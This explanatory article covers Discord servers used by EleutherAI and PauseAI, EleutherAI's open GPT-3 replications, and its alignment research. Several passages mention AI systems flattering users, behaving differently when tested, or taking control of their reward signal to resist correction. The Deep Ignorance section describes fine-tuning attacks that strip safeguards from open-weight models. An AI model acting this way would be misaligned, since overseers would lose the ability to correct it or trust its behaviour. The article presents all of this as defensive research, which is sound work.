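# Discord Servers in AI Research and AI Safety Activism

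## What is a Discord server, and how does it differ from a public forum?

Discord is a free service where people talk by text, voice and video in communities called servers. Gamers are still its main users, and most servers are small and private. But since 2020 volunteers have also used servers to build and study AI models, and since 2023 campaigners have used them to organize protests and lobbying against the development of more powerful AI. The best-known research server belongs to EleutherAI, now a nonprofit institute, which started on Discord in July 2020. The best-known activist server belongs to PauseAI, a movement that started in 2023. Most of what outsiders know about the two groups comes from the groups themselves.

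Discord grew out of an unsuccessful mobile game that Jason Citron's studio released in 2014. While making it, Citron noticed that his team found it hard to work out tactics in online games with the voice software of the time, so he and Stanislav Vishnevskiy built a simpler chat program and released it in May 2015. Players on Reddit soon replaced their links to IRC, an older text-chat system, with links to Discord. In June 2020 the company began promoting Discord as a place for any group to talk, rather than mainly as a product for gamers. About 200 million people used it each month in 2025.

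Discord still has the lighthearted tone of a gaming platform. In *EleutherAI*, an account of the group by its members, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) considered this an advantage because it made researchers more willing to share partly supported conjectures and failed experiments.

### Inside a server

Despite the name, a Discord server is a space on Discord's own machines. The company's documentation for programmers calls it a "guild." Discord sorts servers by how people join them. Friend and community servers require an invitation link, while discoverable servers appear in a public directory and anyone can join from there. Requiring an invitation can be a weak barrier, because links to community servers never expire and groups can post them publicly. PauseAI, for example, posts a link in its public entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do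 the most good they can.

Once inside, a member sees a list of channels. A text channel is a running stream of messages, usually on one topic. In a voice channel, members can talk without calling anyone. They click to enter, and, as Discord explains, others on the server can see who is there and join them. Since 2021 members have also been able to open a thread, a side conversation that branches off a channel and closes after a period of inactivity. In forum channels, added in 2022, every post starts its own thread, which makes part of a server more like an old-fashioned message board.

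The Discord server run by Wikipedia's volunteers illustrates how roles and bots work. According to Wikipedia's Discord help page as of 2024, a newcomer first sees a default set of channels, including a read-only one for rules, and can choose more from a menu. An editor who links a Wikipedia account receives a role called "Authenticated Users" and can then post in more channels and share images. Moderators and Wikipedia administrators have channels that ordinary members cannot see. The server also uses bots, which are programs that take part in a server much as members do. One checks the Wikipedia accounts, and another records arrivals, departures, edits and deletions for the moderators.

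When Phang and colleagues described EleutherAI's server in 2022, it had a plainer layout, with channels for general discussion and projects and only a few private ones for moderation and administration. They called this arrangement public by default and compared it to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen to people work.

### One question in four places

A newcomer who wants to know which AI safety papers to read first could ask on any of the dozens of Discord servers listed in *Communities*. This directory comes from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that connects volunteers with AI safety projects. It also lists the Reddit forum r/ControlProblem, the discussion site LessWrong and several groups on Slack, a workplace chat program. The course provider BlueDot Impact runs one of the Slack groups, which is open by invitation only.

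Anyone on the web can read a post on Reddit or LessWrong. To read a Discord channel, a person needs an account, membership in the server and a role that gives access to the channel. They can then usually read everything posted there before they joined. Phang and colleagues called EleutherAI's discussions "publicly accessible and searchable", meaning that anyone could join the server and search them from inside Discord. BigScience, another collaboration that built a large open model, had a narrower audience because it worked in a Slack that only participants could enter. Groups that use Discord can also work in private. LAION, a group that publishes datasets for training AI, had a public server in 2022 but did a substantial part of its research on a second, private one. The descriptions of BigScience and LAION come from Phang and colleagues, who were explaining why EleutherAI was more open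 than its peers and so had a reason to emphasize the contrast.

Search engines can find questions posted on Reddit and LessWrong. Discourse, whose software runs many web forums, describes how it detects a search engine's crawler and serves it a plain page with the full text of each discussion. Closed Slack workspaces don't appear in search results, and Discord channels mostly didn't either until late 2026. Discord conceded in its October 27, 2026 announcement, *Making Content from Discoverable Servers Easier to Discover*, that many message boards had moved into Discord and left valuable information "locked in Discord conversations, inaccessible to the wider internet".

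Discord is making content visible on the web only from discoverable servers, of which there are more than 63,000. Each must have at least 1,000 members, be at least eight weeks old and have administrators who chose to list it. Since November 16, every discoverable server has had a public web page, which may carry automated summaries of its open channels. Some individual messages are due to appear on those pages and in web search from mid-December. Keverenge (2026) reported in *PSA* that the published messages will carry no usernames and that Discord will include nothing from before the December rollout. Adults in the United States and most other countries are included unless they opt out, while those in the European Union, the United Kingdom and a few other countries must opt in. Administrators can withdraw any channel.

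The new search feature will therefore leave out what people wrote on the AI servers from 2020 until the rollout. Some of it is already on the web through Answer Overflow, an outside service that copies threads from participating servers onto pages that search engines can index, as the Linux project Universal Blue explained in *Need help?* when it adopted the service. *Alternative to Discord*, a thread from PauseAI's server, is readable there without an account. The original poster complains that Discord is a "HUGE barrier to entry for your average uncle on the street" and proposes adding Telegram, a simpler messaging app.

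The order of replies differs too. Reddit and LessWrong nest each reply under the comment it answers, and readers' votes move comments up or down, so a good answer that arrives a day late can still end up near the top. Discord and Slack show messages in the order they were sent. In a busy Discord channel, the question about papers may scroll off the screen within an hour, answered or not. A thread keeps the replies together if somebody opens one. Phang and colleagues admitted that having few discussion channels led to cross-talk and some chaos, but they thought it also made members more aware of one another's projects.

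The legal owner of a message doesn't always control whether it stays available. Under Discord's and Reddit's terms, authors own their messages and give the company a broad license to use them. Slack's contracts assign messages to the organization that runs the workspace. For someone looking for an old answer, control matters more than ownership. The owner of a Discord server can delete a channel or the entire server, and Discord offers no built-in way to export a server's history. Slack workspace administrators can export theirs, though in 2022 Slack began hiding messages older than 90 days from groups on its free plan. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, holds that site's database, but a separate site, GreaterWrong, also serves the posts and comments in a different layout.

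### Language models, alignment and the pause

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous number of passages. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. After hundreds of billions of these predictions, the model can answer questions, translate or write code, still by producing one token at a time. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and powerful enough computers can run the model, examine it or train it further.

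In 2020 OpenAI built GPT-3, a language model that had 175 billion parameters (roughly, weights) according to *About Us*, an early page from the group EleutherAI. OpenAI let approved users send text to the model and receive its output, but kept the weights private. Hobbyists therefore needed permission to use the model, and could not study how it reached an answer or keep a version that OpenAI withdrew. The people who gathered on EleutherAI's server were mostly software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Phang and colleagues say they wanted a comparable model to be open to public use and scrutiny, partly so that its dangers would not stay hidden. Their method was open replication, which means rebuilding a model that its maker has kept private and publishing the code, data and weights. The standing objection is that careless and malicious users can also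 get published weights, and nobody can recall them. EleutherAI calls the technology "highly promising and potentially dangerous", and argues that a handful of companies should not decide its future alone.

Alignment refers to both the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and the research on that problem. Developers train models by rewarding behavior they can measure, and a model can learn a goal that is close to the intended one but not the same. For example, if people reward answers they like, the model may learn to flatter them. EleutherAI studies this failure, known as sycophancy, along with deception and evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. Tests are less reliable if the model behaves differently when it notices them. Many people on these servers fear that the same gap between intended and learned goals could lead to catastrophe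 in a system far more capable than humans. AI safety is a broader term that also includes misuse and accidents.

That fear is behind the demand for a pause. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, described PauseAI's demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. PauseAI wants a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable systems, but not on using existing ones, with ways to verify compliance and a permanent body to enforce it. The capability threshold is less settled. PauseAI's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum sets it at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", an OpenAI model from March 2023 that newer models overtook long ago.

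Da Rui and Fournes agree with critics that a pause by only one party would not be a long-term solution, so they ask for a treaty. When told that such a treaty is unachievable, they reply that this belief is a major reason nobody tries. They also see the pause as a means to an end, and would support a better means if one appeared. Other campaigns have different demands. According to Alignment Ecosystem Development, ControlAI, which also has a Discord server, wants a global ban on artificial superintelligence until people know how to control it.

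### How large the servers are

Discord's directory gives two numbers for each server. "Members" counts all accounts that have joined, including those whose owners never return. "Online" counts accounts that connected recently, even if they posted nothing. In May 2026, Discord's *Discover Your Next Favorite Server* showed 13,908 members and 1,002 online for Gray Swan Arena, where people compete to break the safeguards of AI models. Across the eleven servers on that page, about 5 to 14 percent of members were online. Discord warns that both numbers are approximate.

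EleutherAI's figure is old and secondhand. In early 2023 a Reddit user called the server "intimidatingly huge", with more than 20,000 members and 3,000 online, in a thread that an EleutherAI organizer had opened under the name StellaAthena. That would mean about 15 percent of members were online, which is close to the top of the range in Discord's directory, so the numbers are plausible. Far fewer people do regular work for EleutherAI. In December 2026 its website listed 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. PauseAI's closest figure to a server member count is the number of people who apply to volunteer, whether or not they ever use Discord.

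| Server | Group founded | Purpose | Latest size, and what it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 2020 | Open AI research, including alignment | More than 20,000 registered members; 3,000 online (early 2023, a Reddit user's count) |
| LAION | 2021 | Public datasets and models for AI research | No dated count |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Campaign for an international pause | No dated member count; about 200 volunteer applications a month across all national groups (mid-2026) |
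| ControlAI | 2023 | Campaign for a ban on superintelligence until people can control it | No dated count |

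## How did volunteers on a Discord server build open versions of GPT-3?

Between March 2021 and February 2022, volunteers on EleutherAI's server published four language models with more than a billion parameters each. The group never rebuilt GPT-3 at its full size of 175 billion parameters; its largest model had 20 billion. Anyone could download its two best models, which performed about as well as, or somewhat better than, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to. The evidence comes mostly from the members' own papers and blog posts, which journalists also relied on.

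### From a joke to a server

Connor Leahy had already tried to rebuild GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, on tensor processing units (TPUs), machine-learning chips that Google lent to researchers. He was on TPU Podcast, a Discord server run by the developer Shawn Presser. On July 3, 2020, he posted a link there to a Google paper about spreading a giant model across many chips, and suggested that members "give OpenAI a run for their money". Leo Gao replied, "this but unironically". Both messages appear in EleutherAI's *FAQ*. Leahy later told VentureBeat that the group began as "something of a joke".

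Leahy, Gao and a third founder, Sid Black, soon filled their host's channels with plans and decided to open their own server. Some sources date EleutherAI to July 3, 2020, the day of the joke, and others to July 7, the day the new server opened. In an anniversary post on July 7, 2021, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that the server had opened exactly one year earlier, which makes July 7 the better founding date. The server was first called LibreAI. Members suggested replacements, and the organizers chose EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty.

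The founders did not expect to get very far, but they had free chips and little else to do during the pandemic.

### How an idea became a project

By 2022 the server had a routine for running projects, which Phang and colleagues described. Nobody assigned projects. Usually a member got an idea from a new paper or a question left over from earlier work, and ran the first experiments alone. If the idea held up and others were interested, the member recruited volunteers. Once the plan was clear enough, the team could ask for time on the group's shared computers. It might also get its own channel, where it discussed technical problems and other members could read updates or offer help. Organizers announced finished projects to the whole server.

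EleutherAI's training dataset, the Pile, went through most of these steps in 2020, before anyone had written them down. The volunteers built it because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so anyone who wanted to rebuild the model had to collect their own. The obvious source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that goes back to 2008, but the volunteers thought most of it was dreadful. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Pile* that a model would learn more from a mixture of carefully chosen sources than from web pages alone.

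Gao led the project and wrote its main code. The project had its own channel, #the-pile. Laurence Golding, a web developer who joined the server out of boredom after seeing a Reddit post, spent a month collecting and cleaning text. Google's research program supplied the computing for the tests, and OpenAI gave the team free credits to test GPT-3 on the new dataset. The paper went online on New Year's Day 2021. The Eye, a group of data archivists, hosted the finished files, and EleutherAI published the code so that others could rebuild the dataset or make their own version.

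The paper had twelve authors, who all helped with its design and writing. Gao and colleagues also listed what each of them did:

| Contributor | Main work on the Pile |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Led the project, wrote the main code, ran the tests, and processed web pages, two archives of research papers and a set of chat logs |
| Stella Biderman | Coordinated the project and led the data analysis and documentation |
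| Sid Black | Wrote code to train and test models; processed YouTube subtitles, Stack Exchange and GitHub |
| Laurence Golding | Removed duplicates; processed pages that Reddit users had linked to |
| Travis Hoppe | Processed court opinions, medical abstracts, grant abstracts and philosophy papers |
| Charles Foster | Analyzed topics; processed patents |
| Jason Phang | Measured how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicted the text; advised the project |
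| Horace He | Analyzed bias and sentiment |
| Anish Thite | Measured profanity; processed Hacker News, a technology forum |
| Noa Nabeshima | Processed GitHub |
| Shawn Presser | Processed books by unpublished authors |
| Connor Leahy | Wrote model training code and the discussion of alignment |

Much of this work was tedious but easy to divide, which suited volunteers. Each source needed its own program to download the text and clean it. GitHub, where programmers share code, was one of the harder sources because its search returns at most 1,000 results. The volunteers got around the limit by running separate searches for projects in many narrow size ranges. They kept projects that more than 100 users had starred, then took a random 95 gigabytes of the 631 they had collected. For web pages, they trained a small program to recognize text resembling pages that Reddit users had voted for.

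The finished Pile held 825 gibibytes of text (about 886 gigabytes) from 22 sources, 14 of which the team had assembled itself. The team repeated the sources it rated highest, so that a model would train on Wikipedia three times for every pass through the web pages. Counting these repeats, web pages made up 18 percent of the training text, biomedical papers 14 percent and published books 12 percent. The team left out the US Congressional Record because it contained so much extremely racist material. Members also considered adding Discord conversations, but according to EleutherAI they decided against it because people on Discord might not expect their messages to end up in a public dataset and collecting them would probably break Discord's terms. They did include logs from the public IRC channels of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system.

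To test whether the variety helped, the team trained three models of the same design, each with 1.3 billion parameters and about 40 gigabytes of training text. One used text from the Pile, one used unfiltered web pages, and one used CC-100, an existing collection of filtered web pages. The team measured bits per byte, roughly the average amount of information a model lacks about the next byte of unseen text, so lower scores are better. On Pile text held back from training, the Pile model scored 0.94, the unfiltered web model 1.13, and the CC-100 model 1.33.

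That test favored the Pile model, which had trained on the same kinds of text. The two models nearly tied on LAMBADA, an older test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the Pile model was right 50.1 percent of the time and the CC-100 model 49.7 percent. The Pile's largest gains were in subjects the volunteers had deliberately added, such as medicine, law, mathematics and computer code.

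The books were a legal risk. They came from Presser's online copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Gao and colleagues argued that training on copyrighted text was fair use in the United States, but they acknowledged that the site hosting the books did not have the owners' permission. They counted five sources in the Pile that had been collected against a website's terms and without giving the authors a chance to consent. Copyright disputes in 2023 led EleutherAI to start removing parts of the dataset. In 2025 it and several partners released a replacement, the Common Pile, which contains only openly licensed text.

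### Four models on donated chips

According to Analytics India Magazine, Google's TPU Research Cloud gives approved researchers free use of clusters of more than 1,000 of its chips. Leahy still had access from his work on GPT-2, but in October 2020 EleutherAI described its access as limited and "preemptible", meaning Google could take the chips back at any time. By then, the largest model the volunteers had fully trained had 1.3 billion parameters, though they had also partly trained one with 100 billion.

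Their code, GPT-Neo, relied on a little-used Google library that split a model across many TPUs. Members hated the library and its documentation. They trained two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on the Pile, but left the models on their hard drives for months because they considered them practice for something much bigger. They released the weights on March 21, 2021. The response surprised them. *Wired* wrote about the models, and by July people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

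By then the group had a second donor. EleutherAI had worked out that a model like GPT-3 would take at least two years to train on Google's chips, VentureBeat reported. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers, then offered its GPUs, the graphics chips most AI developers use to train models. Biderman announced the deal on the server on January 2, 2021. CoreWeave would supply enough GPUs to train a model of GPT-3's size, and in return EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. CoreWeave wanted a model that its own customers could use, and EleutherAI hoped to have one by August.

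August passed without a full-size model. In its anniversary post, EleutherAI reported that its new code, GPT-NeoX, could handle a model with 175 billion parameters, but that a worldwide GPU shortage was delaying the project. In the meantime, members used spare TPUs to train a medium-sized model. Ben Wang wrote simpler code for it, and he and Aran Komatsuzaki released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021.

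Wang announced that GPT-J performed about as well as Curie, one of four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to. OpenAI did not say how large they were, so the volunteers had to guess. In the Pile paper, they assumed that the smallest, Ada, had 2.7 billion parameters. A year later, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) estimated 350 million for Ada, 1.3 billion for Babbage, 6.7 billion for Curie and 175 billion for DaVinci. Its results also support Wang's claim. It compared GPT-J and Curie on 16 language tests without showing either model any worked examples. Curie was ahead on 12 of them, but on all except one the gap was less than three percentage points.

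The volunteers eventually used the GPUs from CoreWeave to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which people could download from February 9, 2022, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Training took 1,830 hours, or about 76 days, on 96 GPUs in twelve machines. No single GPU could hold the model, so each machine split a complete copy across its eight GPUs. The twelve machines processed different batches of text and combined their corrections to the weights. In total, the model processed about 470 billion tokens during training.

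The team could train the full-size model only once, so it estimated the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights, from figures OpenAI had published for models with 13 and 175 billion parameters. A programming mistake gave every layer two separate normalization steps, which keep the numbers inside the model in a stable range, where the design called for one shared step. By the time somebody noticed, training was too far along to restart. Small experiments afterward suggested that the mistake did no harm.

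GPT-NeoX-20B beat Curie on 13 of the same 16 tests, while DaVinci, the full-sized GPT-3, beat GPT-NeoX-20B on 14. The widest reliable gap was in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where DaVinci answered 41 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-NeoX-20B 26 percent. EleutherAI made these measurements itself, but it used testing software that it had published, so others could check them. The team also tested how much its own models improved when it showed them five worked examples first, but it could not afford to run the same test on GPT-3 because OpenAI charged for access.

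| Model | Released | Parameters (share of GPT-3's) | Donated hardware | Comparison with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | March 2021 | 1.3 billion (0.7%) | Google TPUs | About the estimated size of Babbage |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | March 2021 | 2.7 billion (1.5%) | Google TPUs | Between Babbage and Curie in estimated size |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion (3.4%) | Google TPUs | Performed about as well as Curie |
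| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion (11.4%) | 96 CoreWeave GPUs | Better than Curie on most tests, worse than DaVinci on most |

Phang and colleagues say that each release was the largest public English model of its kind at the time. The claim holds for the first three only if an 11-billion-parameter model is excluded, which was already public but performed worse than much smaller ones. When Black and colleagues included private models, GPT-NeoX-20B was only the thirteenth-largest of its type in the world. They published it partly so that safety researchers outside the big companies would have a model to study. Not everyone concerned about AI risk agreed with that decision.

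### What working in public gained, and what it cost

Phang and colleagues credit much of this output to doing the research in public. They say feedback came quickly because researchers with similar problems read the channels and offered advice. Members around the world kept different hours, so somebody was usually awake to answer. People took discussions seriously because they could soon lead to experiments. Their example is VQGAN-CLIP, a program that makes pictures from text. Once its code was on the server in a form anyone could run, other members made many improved versions.

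They also value the channels' reports of failed experiments, which are rare in traditional research settings, but they give no example of a project that such a report saved. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper is better evidence of the habit of reporting failures. It describes the team's programming mistake, admits that the training settings were almost certainly not the best ones, and says the team could not explain why the model did so badly on one of the tests.

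The third claim is that newcomers could join easily. Phang and colleagues had seen people with no research experience and little computer science become core contributors or project leaders within weeks. They call this evidence anecdotal, but there are named examples. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate at Pennsylvania State University, started as a "lurker", reading without posting. Five months later he was helping to develop GPT-NeoX, and he became one of the three lead authors of the paper. Shivanshu Purohit heard about the group on another Discord server, watched for a while, and went on to help test GPT-NeoX-20B. Both of them stayed, and nobody has counted the people who looked in and left. The server also told complete beginners to read along and take their basic questions elsewhere.

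Phang and colleagues compare their method to open-source software, where so many people can inspect a program that somebody is likely to spot each bug. The normalization mistake is a small counterexample, since the GPT-NeoX code was public throughout and nobody caught the error in time. A large training run costs too much to repeat, so finding the bug a month later helps little.

The main drawback Phang and colleagues acknowledge is that volunteers drift away. Unpaid contributors who had started out enthusiastic did less and less, handed work in late or never finished it, which slowed everyone else down. Phang and colleagues give no figures, but author lists offer a rough idea of who stayed. Seven of the twelve people credited on the Pile paper, including all three founders, were also among the seventeen credited on the GPT-NeoX-20B paper a year later. So there was a stable core, though the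 other ten had not been credited on the earlier paper. But author lists leave out anyone who quit before publication, and those are the volunteers Phang and colleagues were complaining about.

Working in public also meant that outsiders could publish the group's ideas without credit, and that organizers could not vet every conversation for potentially dangerous information. Phang and colleagues considered the first risk acceptable and relied on the community's norms to limit the second.

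On March 2, 2023, EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a nonprofit research institute, because most of its volunteers could not keep up advanced research on top of a 40-hour job. Many core members had already taken jobs elsewhere or started their own organizations. Leahy and Black had left to run a new company, Conjecture. Biderman, Purohit and Curtis Huebner took over, and the Discord server stayed open to everyone. More than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time. Funding came from donations and grants, with backers including Hugging Face, CoreWeave and the image-generation company Stability AI. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that nonprofit status had made it possible to accept money from such companies.

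The announcement also changed the group's aims. Other organizations were now releasing large models, so EleutherAI no longer had to build one whenever it wanted to study one.

### How much was due to Discord?

Hardware limited the size of the models. In mid-2021 the volunteers had code that they believed could train a model the size of GPT-3, but they didn't have enough chips. If training time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, even the 96 GPUs that trained GPT-NeoX-20B would have needed nearly two years to train a model with 175 billion parameters on the same amount of text.

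The server's members could not have filled the gap themselves. They considered linking volunteers' home computers, as Folding@home does for protein research, but decided against it. They said that training a single model in scattered pieces was unlikely to work well, that they would never attract enough people to beat the computing power they already had, and that they had no practical way to stop a malicious participant from spoiling the results.

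A few skilled people also mattered a great deal. Leahy brought his experience with GPT-2 and his access to Google's chips. Two people are credited with GPT-J. Black was the lead developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, Biderman was its lead scientist and project manager, and only three others worked with them on the main training system. The tests, the documentation and above all the Pile needed more people, so the crowd on the server made the most difference there.

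Several early members say that the pandemic gave them time and made them want company. Phang, then a doctoral student at New York University, described the server as a replacement for conversations around the water cooler. In 2021, Leahy credited luck: "Right place, right time, right people." The pandemic helps to explain how the group started better than how it kept going, since members wrote 28 papers in the 18 months before the institute's launch, when many offices and universities had reopened.

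Discord brought those people together. The founders met on one server, and their recruits came from Reddit and other servers. Most of the recruits lacked the credentials that a university or company would have asked for, but they could watch the work for weeks before offering to help. Golding and Hallahan probably would not have found their way into a conventional laboratory in 2020. Such a project could also be organized without an open Discord server, as BigScience showed by building its model in a closed Slack workspace.

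## What did EleutherAI's alignment channels produce, and did open models help safety?

EleutherAI's alignment work began with conversations in one channel and grew to include reading groups, essays, a family of models for studying how training works, and a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of models that anyone can download. Much of this research depended on open weights or open training data. Whether publishing models has made AI safer overall is less clear. Connor Leahy, who led the group through its first releases, now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Outsiders know about the channels from EleutherAI's own posts, but the research papers are detailed enough for others to check.

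### From one channel to many

EleutherAI's accounts of its early interest in safety don't quite match. In its 2021 anniversary post, it called safety research "always a primary motivation" for its work. In a post from around 2023 about its alignment research, it recalled that many core members had thought alignment important but had mainly discussed it in the #alignment channel while working on other projects. Both accounts can be true, because the founders wanted a large model partly so that safety researchers could study one, but building it was mostly engineering.

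The conversations did influence people who had come for the engineering. Shivanshu Purohit joined because he was curious about the attempt to rebuild GPT-3, and said the server made him focus on AI safety for the first time. A member called Zermelane found the server "an unexpectedly terrifying place", where people chatted about a good test result and then joked just as happily about a future AI taking the Earth apart.

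As the server grew, the single alignment channel became a group of channels on different parts of the problem. Members also started reading groups. One used a modified version of researcher Richard Ngo's curriculum for a Cambridge course on AI safety. Another covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Phang and colleagues say the reading groups met by voice, though members did nearly everything else on the server in text. They also say that a series of blog posts on technical alignment came largely out of server discussions.

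By the time of the later post, alignment had become the main concern of much of the leadership. All three founders had left to work on it full-time, Leahy and Sid Black at Conjecture and Leo Gao at OpenAI. Their successors thought the field was too young to commit to one grand strategy. As they saw it, researchers would propose an approach, somebody would find a counterexample, and the flaw often proved too deep to fix. They preferred to pick promising projects and change course when they learned something new.

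Most of EleutherAI's recent alignment work had gone into interpretability, including projects with channels named #interpreting-across-time and #interpreting-across-depth. Another project, alignment-minetest, aimed to build a testing ground in Minetest, an open-source block-building game. It was motivated by the worry that an AI system may interfere with any mechanism for correcting it, because both are part of the same world. In the standard example, a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what its developers wanted. EleutherAI had not seen this happen in any deployed system but expected it to matter more as systems became more capable.

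### What might happen as language models grow

On June 2, 2021, Leo Gao published *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021), a long post that EleutherAI called its first contribution to the wider alignment community. Gao wanted to share what EleutherAI members had learned from training large models because he thought alignment researchers elsewhere might not know it. He thanked Leahy and several others for discussions but stressed that the opinions were his own.

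Gao began with what a program would need to know to predict text perfectly. In his example, a model that predicts Wikipedia articles could do well enough by learning which words tend to go together. Modeling the articles' writers and subjects would take far more effort than the task requires. If the developers then add tweets to the training text, a model that knows only word patterns has to learn almost everything again, while a model of human writers can reuse most of what it knows. Gao concluded that enough varied text should push a model toward concepts like the ones people use.

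He thought this mattered for safety because two models could give identical answers for different reasons. A model that had learned only surface patterns might pass every test and then fail when the world changed. If a model had humanlike concepts, researchers might be able to find and use them, and its failures would be easier to predict.

The next step drew on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model's errors will shrink as its developers use more computing power to train it. This trend must eventually end, because no model can predict human writing perfectly. In Gao's weak scenario, models keep improving but never reason well enough to be very useful or dangerous. In his strong scenario, they follow the trend until they have learned nearly everything that can be learned from text about the people who wrote it.

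Gao warned that in the strong scenario, a model might improve quickly at logic with little advance sign in its overall error rate. Training rewards a model more for common, simple patterns than for rare, complicated ones, so a grammatical paragraph full of false statements scores better than a true one with bad grammar. A model might therefore spend a long time learning spelling and the names of small towns before it runs out of easy things to learn and starts improving at logic.

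He then listed ways to use such a model safely. The most ambitious was to find the model's internal representation of human values and use it as a goal for another system, which he gave about a 10 percent chance of working. He also considered having models imitate careful people, help human judges, or answer only scientific questions.

Gao expected experiments to prove some of this wrong within a year. Later models reason much better than GPT-3, so they did not stall as they would have in the weak scenario. But the strong scenario doesn't fully describe what happened either, because developers trained models with rewards for correct answers as well as on text prediction. Gao had mentioned that a better training objective could bring capable models sooner and undermine his reasoning.

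### Pythia: watching a model learn

GPT-NeoX-20B and its predecessors let researchers study finished models. To find out when and why a model learned something, researchers needed copies from different stages of training and a record of the data it had been trained on by each stage. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) supplied both for 16 models.

The models came in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, every model trained on the same text in the same order. Each trained on about 300 billion tokens in total, adjusting its weights after every batch of 1,024 passages. The team saved a copy of each model, or checkpoint, before training, at ten points during the first 512 batches, and after every 1,000 batches, for a total of 154 per model.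 Among the other public model families the team compared, EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo had the most checkpoints, with 30. The team also published a tool that shows which text was in each batch.

The team made the models as alike as possible, even where it expected this to hurt the smaller ones, because it wanted fair comparisons more than high scores. The models still performed about as well as similar ones from other developers.

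Biderman and colleagues tried three experiments that this design made possible:

- **Memorization.** Models sometimes store passages and repeat them word for word. The team asked whether a passage was more likely to stick if it came early or late in training. Its position made no difference, and the memorized passages were scattered through training much as chance would scatter them. Developers therefore cannot protect sensitive text by choosing when a model reads it.
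- **Common and rare facts.** After 65,000 batches, about 45 percent of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose terms were common in the training text. This pattern was largely absent from smaller models and from earlier checkpoints.
- **Gender bias.** The team went back to a checkpoint and repeated the last 7 or 21 percent of training with most of the pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less bias on a test designed to measure it.

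These results describe how models learn, and none is a method for aligning a powerful system. They help safety research because others can use the same models to test explanations of where a behavior comes from. Researchers outside EleutherAI included Pythia in *Hidden Holes* (2024), a study of the topology of language models. EleutherAI reported on its website in November 2026 that people had downloaded its models more than 100 million times and that its research had led to over 200 papers. The download count covers every use, so it doesn't measure how much safety research the models supported.

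### Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out

Open weights create their own safety problem. A company that keeps its weights private can watch what users ask and block dangerous answers, but if the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new text). Developers had tried training finished models to refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous material, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could usually undo this training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material.

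They chose knowledge related to biological weapons. To avoid handling truly dangerous information, they used a public test called WMDP-Bio, whose questions cover neighboring subjects such as virology and laboratory techniques. They then built a filter with two stages. In the first, a simple search checked the training documents for key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on those subjects. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. In the second, a small classifier trained on labeled examples read the rest and removed those it judged to be about the unwanted subject. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

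The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 percent from a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5 percent of the documents there. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, which had the same design as one of the Pythia models, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

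The test also needed work, because always picking the longest of the four answers to each question scored 46 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

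The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Each attack took roughly 17 hours on two GPUs. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing.

| Attack | Model trained on filtered text | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
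|---|---|---|
| Sixteen sample questions and answers in the prompt | Resisted better than an unprotected model | Resisted better than the filtered model |
| Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text | Unwanted knowledge did not return | Protection soon failed |
| Fine-tuning on the biology documents | Largely resisted for 10,000 steps | Protection failed much sooner |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
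| Fine-tuning plus a passage containing the answer | Failed | Failed |

Filtering thus withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as the earlier methods. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They suggest that an attacker would have more trouble getting good training text, because the WMDP documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A model with a search tool could also look up what the filter removed.

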